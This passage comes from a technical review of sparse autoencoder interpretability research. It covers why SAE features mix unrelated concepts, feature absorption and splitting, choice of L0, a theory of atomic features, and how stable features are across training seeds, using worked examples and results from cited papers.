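3. In a monosemantic SAE, the encoder and decoder use the same directions. (They prove that, given the first and last assumptions, this one loses nothing.)
4. Everything is binary. Each concept is fully present or absent, and each feature adds a whole number of concepts to the reconstruction.

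Under these assumptions, the reconstruction error just counts mistakes. Let $S$ be the set of concepts that are present and $\hat{S}$ the set that the SAE rebuilds. The error is the size of their symmetric difference, which is the number of concepts that are in one set but not the other:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = |S| + |\hat{S}| - 2|S \cap \hat{S}|$$

For example, if a vector contains a species and a Latin name but the SAE reconstructs it as a species and a war, the error is 2 because one concept is missing and one is wrongly added.

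Now take three concepts, with $i$ = "contains a Latin name", $j$ = "describes a species" and $k$ = "recounts a war". The SAE has two features and can use both at once ($K = 2$). It could have a pure feature for $j$ and one for $k$. Or it could replace the pure $j$ feature with a joint feature that fires when $i$ and $j$ are both present and adds both to the reconstruction. With three concepts there are eight possible combinations. The shares below are invented:

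| Concepts present | Share of vectors | Error with features $j$ and $k$ | Error with features $i{+}j$ and $k$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| $i$ | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| $j$ | 4% | 0 | 1 |
| $k$ | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| $i$ and $j$ | 12% | 1 | 0 |
| $i$ and $k$ | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| $j$ and $k$ | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| $i$, $j$ and $k$ | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The two dictionaries differ in only four rows. The joint feature gains when $i$ and $j$ occur together, with or without $k$, and loses when $j$ occurs without $i$. So it has the lower error exactly when

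$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of that exact combination. With these numbers, the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.05.

The two sides add up to the total probability of $j$, so the condition is equivalent to $P(i \mid j) > \frac{1}{2}$, meaning that more than half of the vectors that contain a species also contain a Latin name. Here, 13 out of 18 do, or 72%.

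The joint dictionary is also sparser, with an L0 of 0.32 compared to 0.37 for the pure one. Mencattini and colleagues prove that if a monosemantic SAE never reconstructs an absent concept, its L0 and reconstruction error add up to the average number of concepts present, which is 0.52 here. So a monosemantic SAE that matched the joint dictionary's error of 0.07 would need an L0 of at least 0.45 and a third feature.

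If the SAE can use only one feature at a time ($K = 1$), the condition becomes $p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j$, which is easier to satisfy. Training therefore rewards this kind of mixing more often when the limit on active features is tighter.

The joint feature here fires only when a species and a Latin name are both present. One combined concept therefore predicts it, so it isn't a mixed feature by the definition used so far. The measure $P$ still gives it 0.5 because its direction is an equal blend.

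Without the binary assumption, the joint feature can become truly mixed. Suppose it can fire at any strength and the SAE projects each vector onto the feature's direction. On a vector with only $j$, the feature adds half of $i$ and half of $j$. The error is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, compared with 1 if it doesn't fire. Firing on either concept alone therefore reduces the error. With the shares in the table, the average error falls from 0.07 to 0.035, and L0 rises from 0.32 to 0.39. Whether training favors this depends on the sparsity penalty, which fits what Chanin and colleagues saw with positively correlated concepts.

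Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training data, not the architecture or the optimizer. This follows at most for a fixed dictionary size, because the mixing in this example comes from having two features for three concepts.

### Correlation or co-occurrence?

Chanin and colleagues say that correlation between concepts causes mixing. Mencattini and colleagues say the cause is instead how often the concepts occur together, and that correlation is at best a proxy for this.

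Training favors the joint feature over the pure one when $P(i \mid j) > \frac{1}{2}$, even if the two concepts are uncorrelated. If Latin names appeared in 60% of all vectors regardless of subject, their correlation with species would be zero, but training would still favor the joint feature. If they appeared in 40% of vectors with a species and 2% of other vectors, training would favor the pure species feature despite the strong correlation.

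However, the second example is unrealistic. A joint feature also has to outperform a pure Latin-name feature, which requires $P(j \mid i) > \frac{1}{2}$. If the concepts are independent, each must then be present in more than half of all vectors. SAEs rely on concepts being rare, and two rare concepts can meet both conditions only if they are strongly correlated.

Most of the remaining disagreement seems to come from the decoder bias, the fixed vector that an SAE adds to every reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues let their SAEs learn one, and Mencattini and colleagues set it to zero. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 whenever concept 1 is present. Without a bias, the amount of concept 2 that minimises its error is $P(2 \mid 1)$, the probability of concept 2 when concept 1 is present. With a bias, the bias already supplies the amount of concept 2 that is typical when the feature is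 silent. The best amount for the feature is then the difference, $P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$. For the four settings that Chanin and colleagues used, this gives:

| Setting | $P(2 \mid 1)$ | $P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$ | Best amount, no bias | Best amount, with bias | What the trained feature absorbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Concept 2 only alongside concept 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A positive amount |
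| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A positive amount, if the penalty was weak |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | A negative amount |

The calculation with a bias gets the sign right in all four settings. It also predicts that in the independent setting the bias itself should contain 0.2 of concept 2, which is what Chanin and colleagues found. (The calculation keeps the encoder fixed, so the exact amounts are only approximate.)

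So each account fits the SAEs studied in its own paper. Most real SAEs have a decoder bias, so the account based on correlation fits them better.

### Concepts that never occur together

Neither account explains the beetles-and-wars feature. If descriptions of species never occur with descriptions of wars, then $p_{ij} + p_{ijk} = 0$, and the condition for a joint feature fails however common the two subjects are. With a decoder bias, hedging predicts the wrong sign, because concepts that exclude each other are negatively correlated. A species feature should therefore include a small negative amount of "war" and fire less on sieges.

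An SAE could still mix concepts in at least three ways. The evidence for all three comes from calculations and artificial data, not from tracing a real mixed feature to its cause.

A feature can mix two subjects that never occur together, such as species and wars, if both often occur with a third concept, such as encyclopedic style. Suppose 20% of vectors contain only the style, 10% contain the style and a species, and 10% contain the style and a war. If all three directions are perpendicular and the SAE has one feature, a pure style feature has an average error of 0.20. The best direction is about 0.93 style, 0.26 species and 0.26 war, which reduces the error to 0.14.

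Chanin and colleagues saw something similar in a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones that occurred only alongside it. When they forced one feature to reconstruct the activations by itself, it included a positive amount of each specific concept.

The minimal pairs in the previous section can be used to test this explanation. Before any threshold, the feature's activation would be 0.93 on an encyclopedia entry about a bridge and 0.26 on a chatty letter about a beetle. Any threshold high enough to set the activation on the bridge entry to zero would do the same for the letter. In the invented results, the feature fired on the letter but not on the bridge entry, which doesn't fit this explanation. The opposite pattern in a real feature would fit it well.

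**Overlapping directions inside the model.** The theory by Mencattini and colleagues assumes perpendicular concepts, but superposition means that many concept directions overlap a little. Suppose the species and war directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, the two subjects are equally common, and only one feature is available for both. A pure species feature has an error of 0 on species and $1 - c^2$ on wars. A feature halfway between them has an error of $(1-c)/2$ on each. The averages are:

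$$\text{pure: } \frac{1-c^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{mixed: } \frac{1-c}{2}$$

If $c = 0$ these are equal, and for any positive overlap below 1 the mixed feature has the lower error. So a small dictionary can merge two concepts that never occur together, just because the model's directions for them are not quite perpendicular. (A decoder bias makes little difference to this if both concepts are rare.)

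*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) gives a more general result for concepts so sparse that two are almost never present at once. When one feature represents a group of concepts, its best direction is the top eigenvector of a matrix built from that group, which is roughly the direction the group has most in common. When the dictionary has enough features for every direction, the best solution gives each direction its own feature.

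The gain from mixing unrelated concepts is probably modest. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed 16,384 nearly random concept directions in a 768-dimensional space. Each concept's largest overlap with any other averaged about 0.15 in absolute value. They estimate that a billion concepts would overlap by about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. At an overlap of $c = 0.15$, the mixed feature's error is 13% lower than the pure one's.

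Directions in real networks aren't random. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when concepts are correlated, a small network can arrange their directions according to which ones occur together. Directions for related concepts, such as beetles and ferns, would then overlap more than those for beetles and sieges, so this arrangement may not help to explain this feature.

Training can get stuck on a feature that mixes concepts even when there are enough features for every concept. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features and two perpendicular concepts that essentially never occur together. One feature fires on both concepts and reconstructs either one as half of the first plus half of the second. The other feature is dead. The loss is 1, although giving each concept its own feature would bring it to 0.

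Small training steps can't improve this. Changing the decoder or encoder to fit one concept better makes it fit the other worse by the same amount. The dead feature never fires, so it gets no training signal to change it.

The two concepts balance exactly in this example only because they are equally important to the loss. If species were more common than wars, the live feature would drift towards species and leave wars unrepresented. But Tang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, there are widespread mixed solutions that can't be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder. Dead features are common in practice, and made up most of the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet.

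This explanation fits the beetles-and-wars feature best of the three, because it requires no shared concept, no overlap and no shortage of features. However, the result is about idealised activations. A researcher could test it on a real SAE by reviving some dead features near the mixed feature and checking whether the mixed feature then splits.

### Mixing in the model itself

In the cases so far, the model has separate directions for the two concepts and the SAE merges them. The model could instead use one direction for both, and the SAE would then have nothing to separate.

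A toy model by Bricken and colleagues, in which a neuron that fires on two unrelated inputs lowers the loss, shows that a network can benefit from treating unrelated things alike. Units can also become polysemantic by accident. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Lecomte and colleagues that sparse regularisation or noise can cause this even when the network has enough dimensions. Polysemantic neurons alone don't show that training rewards features that mix concepts, because an SAE can recover separate directions that pass through the same neurons.

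*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin 2026, AAAI) questions the linear assumption behind SAEs, that an activation vector is a weighted sum of concept directions. Claflin proposes that activations also encode how concepts combine, and that polysemantic units may be computing these combinations. For example, a neuron that responds to "late" and "party" might represent "fashionable".

To test this, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, together with a component that adds linear and nonlinear combinations of the features to the reconstruction. Reconstruction error fell by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. Claflin also replaced the activations with the reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. This change was 52% smaller with the full component, 51% smaller with only its linear part and 9% smaller with only its nonlinear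 part.

So the nonlinear part added only about one percentage point to what the linear part achieved alone. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might capture some of the linear gains. Some direct evidence of nonlinear effects comes from changing one combination feature, which affected formal and emotional words in a way that wasn't additive (p = 0.027). But that was one feature, selected from 7,500 for its strong response to the same kind of text. Claflin also never counted mixed features, so the experiment doesn't show that modelling combinations reduces mixing. The idea also doesn't apply to the beetles-and-wars feature, because those two subjects never occur together and the model has nothing to combine.

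*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) makes a stronger case against a simple linear picture by showing that each type of SAE can isolate only concepts with a suitable geometry. A ReLU feature, for example, fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If no flat boundary separates a concept from the others, a ReLU feature for it must miss some cases or include some that don't belong. Models also seem to represent some concepts in more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. In experiments on artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that violated their geometric assumptions.

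This could produce mixed features, but SAEs can fail without it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 features, on artificial data where every concept was a single direction by construction, and none recovered the concepts perfectly.

A researcher can get some idea of whether the SAE or the model mixed a feature's two subjects by estimating the model's own direction for each. She averages the activation vectors for many species passages and subtracts the average for ordinary text, then does the same for wars. If the two resulting directions are nearly perpendicular and the feature's decoder direction lies between them, the SAE probably did the mixing. If they overlap heavily and the decoder direction matches the part they share, the model already represents the two subjects in partly the same way. The averages will also pick up style and vocabulary, so she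 should match the passages on those first.

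## Dictionary size and sparsity: when mixed features separate

An SAE with fewer features than concepts can lower its loss by mixing concepts within a feature. A larger dictionary separates some of these mixed features, but it also breaks up features that were already clear, and the result depends heavily on L0.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger SAE replace one broad feature from a smaller SAE. Splitting the beetles-and-wars feature into a species feature and a war feature would separate two unrelated concepts, whereas splitting a clear species feature into beetles, ferns and frogs would only change the level of detail.

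In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letters of words, where the right answer is easy to check. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. One of these SAEs had separate, easily understood features for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and tokens starting with a capital "L".

To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the most useful feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the right tokens and few wrong ones. They counted a split when an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold *Tree SAE* (2026) also uses. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

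They also found a problem that is harder to notice, in which a feature that seemed to track tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, didn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction contained a small amount of the "starts with S" direction. This amount was about a fifth of the main feature's, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction.

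Turning off the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. They call this absorption because the specific "short" feature has taken over part of the role of the general "starts with S" feature.

Absorption lowers the loss. Suppose that "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both are present with strength 1.

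- With one feature for each concept, two features are active and the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.
- With a single feature pointing halfway between the two directions, one feature is active with strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$.

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the single feature. The general feature must then be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain "starts with S" twice.

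Unlike hedging, absorption can happen even when the SAE has enough features. In a toy model with four concepts and four features, the SAE recovered every concept when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific one.

Like the joint feature for species and Latin names, the "short" feature has a mixed decoder direction but isn't a mixed feature. The "starts with S" feature also looks clear from the passages that activate it, because its exceptions are passages where it doesn't activate. Finding them requires testing the feature on new passages that fit its label.

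Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. Enlarging an SAE while keeping L0 low can therefore make absorption worse. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it only includes cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature makes most of the contribution in its place.

### When L0 is wrong

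Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, roughly the number of concepts present on an average token, and that SAEs mix concepts when L0 is above or below that value. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice, with lower values giving a sparser description and higher values a more accurate reconstruction.

Their smallest example has five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first concept is positively correlated with the other four. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. They then started another SAE from this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The features for the other four concepts each picked up some of the first concept, or a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative.

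A larger example has 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every feature was affected. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with exactly the right directions. A researcher choosing between these two SAEs by reconstruction error would therefore have discarded the correct one.

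Starting training with too high an L0 is also easier to correct than starting with one that is too low. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the right features, but one that started at 2 and moved to 11 kept many wrong ones.

For real models, where nobody knows the true L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the decoder directions overlap:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \text{average of } |\cos(d_i, d_j)| \text{ over all pairs of features } i \neq j$$

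If many features contain some of the same concept, their directions overlap and $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rises. In the toy model, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of features also did best at roughly that L0 across more than 100 classification tasks. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this standard.

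I would trust the warning about low L0 values more than the figure of 200. For one Gemma layer, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the metric mainly for ruling out bad L0 values. A group of features can also classify well even if each one is somewhat mixed. In the first-letter experiments, single features did best with an L0 of about 25 to 100, depending on the layer. Those experiments used different SAEs and only one kind of concept, so they don't refute the higher figure, but the best L0 may depend on the concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others.

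A low L0 doesn't explain the beetles-and-wars feature either, because it would mix a negative amount of "war" into a species feature, as hedging would.

### A theory of atomic features

If mixing comes from having too few features or too low an L0, then an SAE with enough of both should stop mixing. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem. They assume that a model builds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, and call these directions atomic features, or atoms. Atoms are properties of the model, and an SAE feature may or may not match one.

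They prove that growing SAEs recover a growing list of the most common atoms. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ features recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. The theorem has several conditions:

- Every activation vector is exactly a sum of atoms, with the same number of atoms in each, and the SAE may use that many features at once.
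- The atoms' directions are distinct enough that no two small sets of atoms can produce the same vector.
- Whenever one atom is present, any other given atom is absent at least some fixed fraction of the time.
- The strengths of the atoms vary freely, without any combination of strengths being extremely rare or extremely common.
- Training gets the reconstruction error within a fixed factor of the best possible.

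The guarantee covers few atoms in practice. Suppose the $i$-th most common atom has frequency proportional to $1/i^2$. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the theorem covers about the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ atoms. Even if $C$ were 1, that would be 64 atoms for an SAE with 4,096 features and 362 for one with 131,072. The other features could all be mixtures. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

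The last condition also excludes SAEs that get stuck, like the earlier example with one mixed feature and one dead one.

Peng and colleagues prove a similar result for hierarchies, where a specific atom never occurs without a general one. For example, suppose every text about a cat or a dog is also about a pet:

- With one feature for the family, its best direction is mostly "pet", with a little "cat" and "dog". It fires on both animals.
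- With two features, the best ones are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". No feature fires on all pets.
- With three features, the SAE can represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. This requires two active features for each text, so it also needs a high enough L0.

The theory therefore predicts that a general feature can disappear as an SAE grows and return when it grows further.

### Tests on two embedding models

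Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million vectors from each model. Each text activated 32 features in SAEs with up to 4,096 features, 64 in larger ones with up to 32,768, and 128 in the two largest.

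A decoder direction counted as persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE, meaning a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. In each comparison, no two features could share a match.

| SAE size | Number of larger SAEs | Persistent directions, Gemini | Persistent directions, Nemotron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 8 | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) |
| 4,096 | 5 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) |
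| 32,768 | 2 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) |

About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features survived in all five larger ones. This is hard to explain if larger SAEs replace every feature with narrower ones. When Peng and colleagues retrained the 4,096-feature SAEs with 128 active features, the shares were lower but still above half, at 58.7% and 63.6%.

Dictionary size may explain little of the drop at 32,768 features. Two Gemini SAEs of that size, trained from different random seeds, matched on only 54.5% of their directions. Many features would therefore have failed to persist even without a change in size.

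SAEs trained on different datasets also shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, depending on the pair. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, the overlap was at most 15%.

To test hierarchies, they used three sets of labelled texts:

- **Prefixes:** 200,000 English words, labelled by their first letter and first two letters.
- **Cities:** about 69,000 cities, labelled by country and continent. The texts were questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because no SAE reliably detected the continent without this prompt.
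- **Species:** the scientific and common names of about 123,000 species, labelled at six levels from kingdom to genus.

For each label, the single feature and threshold that worked best on one half of the data were used to measure F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features at every level of all three hierarchies. The largest SAEs were therefore better at finding both general and specific categories.

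The feature for words starting with "a" disappeared and came back, as predicted. This is the share of words with each prefix on which the best "a" feature fired in the Gemini SAEs:

| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate features had taken over "ab", "ap" and "as". The "ab" feature's direction was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction from the largest SAE plus 0.36 times that SAE's "a" direction. This is the same pattern as with "short" and "starts with S".

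However, the middle SAE could use only 32 features per text, while the largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same limit of 128, the "a" feature no longer disappeared, so in this example a larger dictionary wasn't needed to recover the general feature. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too low an L0.

### The "transform" feature

One feature in the 4,096-feature Gemini SAE fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise of toys and films. Peng and colleagues tried to write its decoder direction as a weighted sum of directions from the SAE with 131,072 features. They used a method called orthogonal matching pursuit:

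1. Find the direction in the larger SAE that lines up best with the target.
2. Choose the weight that leaves the smallest remainder.
3. Find the direction that lines up best with the remainder, add it to the sum, and recalculate all the weights.
4. Repeat until the squared length of the remainder is at most 0.05.

This took 17 directions, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the original. The five largest positive weights were:

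$$d_{\text{4K}} \approx 0.68\,d_{\text{transform}} + 0.20\,d_{\text{franchise}} + 0.17\,d_{\text{change}} + 0.16\,d_{\text{electrical}} + 0.06\,d_{\text{maths}} + \text{12 other terms}$$

The names describe the texts that activate each feature in the larger SAE. "Transform" covers the word and its general meaning, and "maths" covers combinations of operations such as rotations and reflections. Three texts that activate the smaller SAE's feature activate these features by different amounts:

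| Feature in the larger SAE | Question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons | Definition of an electrical transformer | List of geometric transformations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transform | 0 | 0.165 | 0.075 |
| Franchise | 0.242 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Change | 0 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| Electrical | 0.032 | 0.299 | 0 |
| Maths | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |

The original feature responds to more than the string "transform". It also fires on the Autobots question and one about CRGO cores (a type of steel core used in electrical transformers), neither of which contains that string. It is mixed, by the same reasoning as for "bank", "lender" and "riverside". The larger SAE separates the subjects fairly well.

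The 17-term sum is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the 131,072 directions were random, the best 17 would usually account for less than a fifth of the target's squared length, but these 17 account for 95%. The five named directions would account for only about 55% if they were perpendicular, so the rest must come from overlaps between directions and from the 12 other terms.

The weights also don't predict when the feature fires. Many texts that activate the "change" feature in the larger SAE don't activate the "transform" feature in the smaller one, even though the "transform" feature's direction contains some "change". A decomposition like this suggests which subjects a feature may mix, but one still has to check them on new passages.

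### What the tests leave open

The "atoms" in these examples are features of another SAE. Peng and colleagues call them proxies, and a larger SAE might split them again. The prefix directions in the SAE with 131,072 features are pure by construction, because the researchers used them as the proxies.

Persistence doesn't prove that a feature is clear either. An equal blend of two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.707 with each, just enough to count as a match. If the beetles-and-wars feature were such a blend, matching a pure species feature in each larger SAE could make it count as persistent. Peng and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.8, which would exclude equal blends but not a feature mostly about species with some war mixed in. They didn't count how many features were mixed at each size.

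A sparse autoencoder of any dictionary size cannot separate concepts that always occur together, so the theorem requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. For hierarchies, the theorem guarantees only that features fire on the right inputs. A "cat" feature could fire on exactly the right texts while its direction contained a negative amount of "pet".

It's also unclear how far these results from embedding models extend to language models, which most SAE research studies. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, while a language model produces one for each token at each layer. Peng and colleagues suggest testing language-model activations next. The evidence so far is mixed. For example, quadrupling the size of a GPT-2 SAE didn't make its features respond more selectively to word senses.

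That result doesn't refute the theory, because the larger SAE could still have been too small or had the wrong L0. But the same explanation would fit almost any mixed feature. To make the theory easier to test, researchers would need to choose L0 by an independent method and predict in advance which mixed features should separate.

### Are there canonical features?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about larger SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define canonical units as a unique and complete set of atomic features, meaning features that don't break down into smaller parts. They argue that small SAEs are incomplete and that the features of large ones aren't atomic.

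Inserting features from a larger GPT-2 SAE into a smaller one showed that the smaller SAE was incomplete. Some features made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already had a similar feature and now represented the same information twice. Others improved it, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", and an SAE with 768 features had nothing similar. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

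This fits the theory of atomic features, which also predicts that small SAEs miss concepts, but the two accounts disagree about large SAEs. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can represent each colour and shape separately, using two features for a blue square. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination and use only one at a time. A sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although they contain no new information.

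Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. It broke the direction of an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

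The parts are therefore informative but incomplete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remaining variance could be specific to Einstein, just as the "ab" direction contained some "a" and a larger component of its own. The Einstein feature may also fire only on Einstein, in which case it isn't mixed.

Peng and colleagues write features of a small SAE as sums of features from a large one. Leask and colleagues do nearly the reverse, writing a large SAE's features as sums of meta-SAE features that resemble those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. A short sum alone can't show which set is more basic. For example, if $p = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, then $u = (p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (p-q)/\sqrt{2}$, so the sums are equally short in both directions.

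Some of the disagreement may come from L0, the average number of features an SAE uses at once. Under the theory of atomic features, combinations like "blue square" appear when an SAE can't use enough features at once, and should separate when it can. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, so their results don't rule this out. A direct test would be to retrain their GPT-2 SAEs at several higher values of L0 and run the meta-SAE again. It would count against the theory if the Einstein direction still broke down into scientists, Germany and fame, and in its favour if those parts became separate features that fired alongside a narrower Einstein feature.

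## Features that look like noise: unstable and dense ones

Many unstable and dense features track something real that is hard to see by reading passages for one feature at a time, though some are probably accidents of training. A feature is unstable if only one of two SAEs trained on the same activations learns it. Such a feature might be an accident because, if the model has one true set of atomic directions, both SAEs should learn many of the same features. Dense features can look like noise because they fire on so many tokens that readers struggle to find a pattern.

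### Comparing SAEs from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE might correspond to feature 9,041 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs matched it with the same feature and both similarities were at least 0.7.

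By this definition, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the share was 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other eight SAEs, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would be missing from all eight. The actual figure was about 35%, so some features reappear much more reliably than others.

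To see whether the unshared features were interpretable, they labelled every feature in two of the SAEs and tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. The average detection score was 0.72. Features that appeared in more of the SAEs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well.

For example, one feature had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked their examples for high scores, so they don't show how common such features are. But this one shows that an unstable feature doesn't have to be noisy, since a short description predicts it fairly well.

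Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 between runs for TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active features on each token. This seems to contradict the results above, but they average the similarity of matched features instead of counting how many pass a threshold. If half the features matched at 0.98 and the other half at 0.62, the average would be 0.80 but the SAEs would share only half their features.

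Too little training data explains some of the instability. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same definition of a shared feature:

| Training tokens | Features shared with the reference SAE |
| --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 16.9% |
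| 50 million | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 million tokens, so a good reconstruction doesn't mean that the features have settled. (In a related experiment, two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show have the same index in both SAEs. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights, and the shares might be lower with different seeds.)

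A feature can also fire on different passages in two SAEs even if its direction hardly changes. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 40 active features per token. After they matched features between SAEs, the decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.81. But on a typical token, only about 23 of the 40 features active in one SAE had a match that was active in the other. Nelson and colleagues also prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the same inputs equally well while activating different features.

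### How often a feature reappears

A comparison of two SAEs can't distinguish a feature that reappears half the time from one that almost always does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. They chose one SAE as the anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its features:

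$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for feature } i}{\text{number of other SAEs}}$$

A feature matches an anchor feature if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two anchor features may share a match, but requiring one-to-one pairs gave nearly the same results.

Here is an invented example with five other SAEs:

| Anchor feature | Highest similarity in each of the other SAEs | Matches | $\hat{p}$ |
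| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.95, 0.90 | 5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.72, 0.55, 0.81, 0.69, 0.76 | 3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.41, 0.38, 0.52, 0.44, 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

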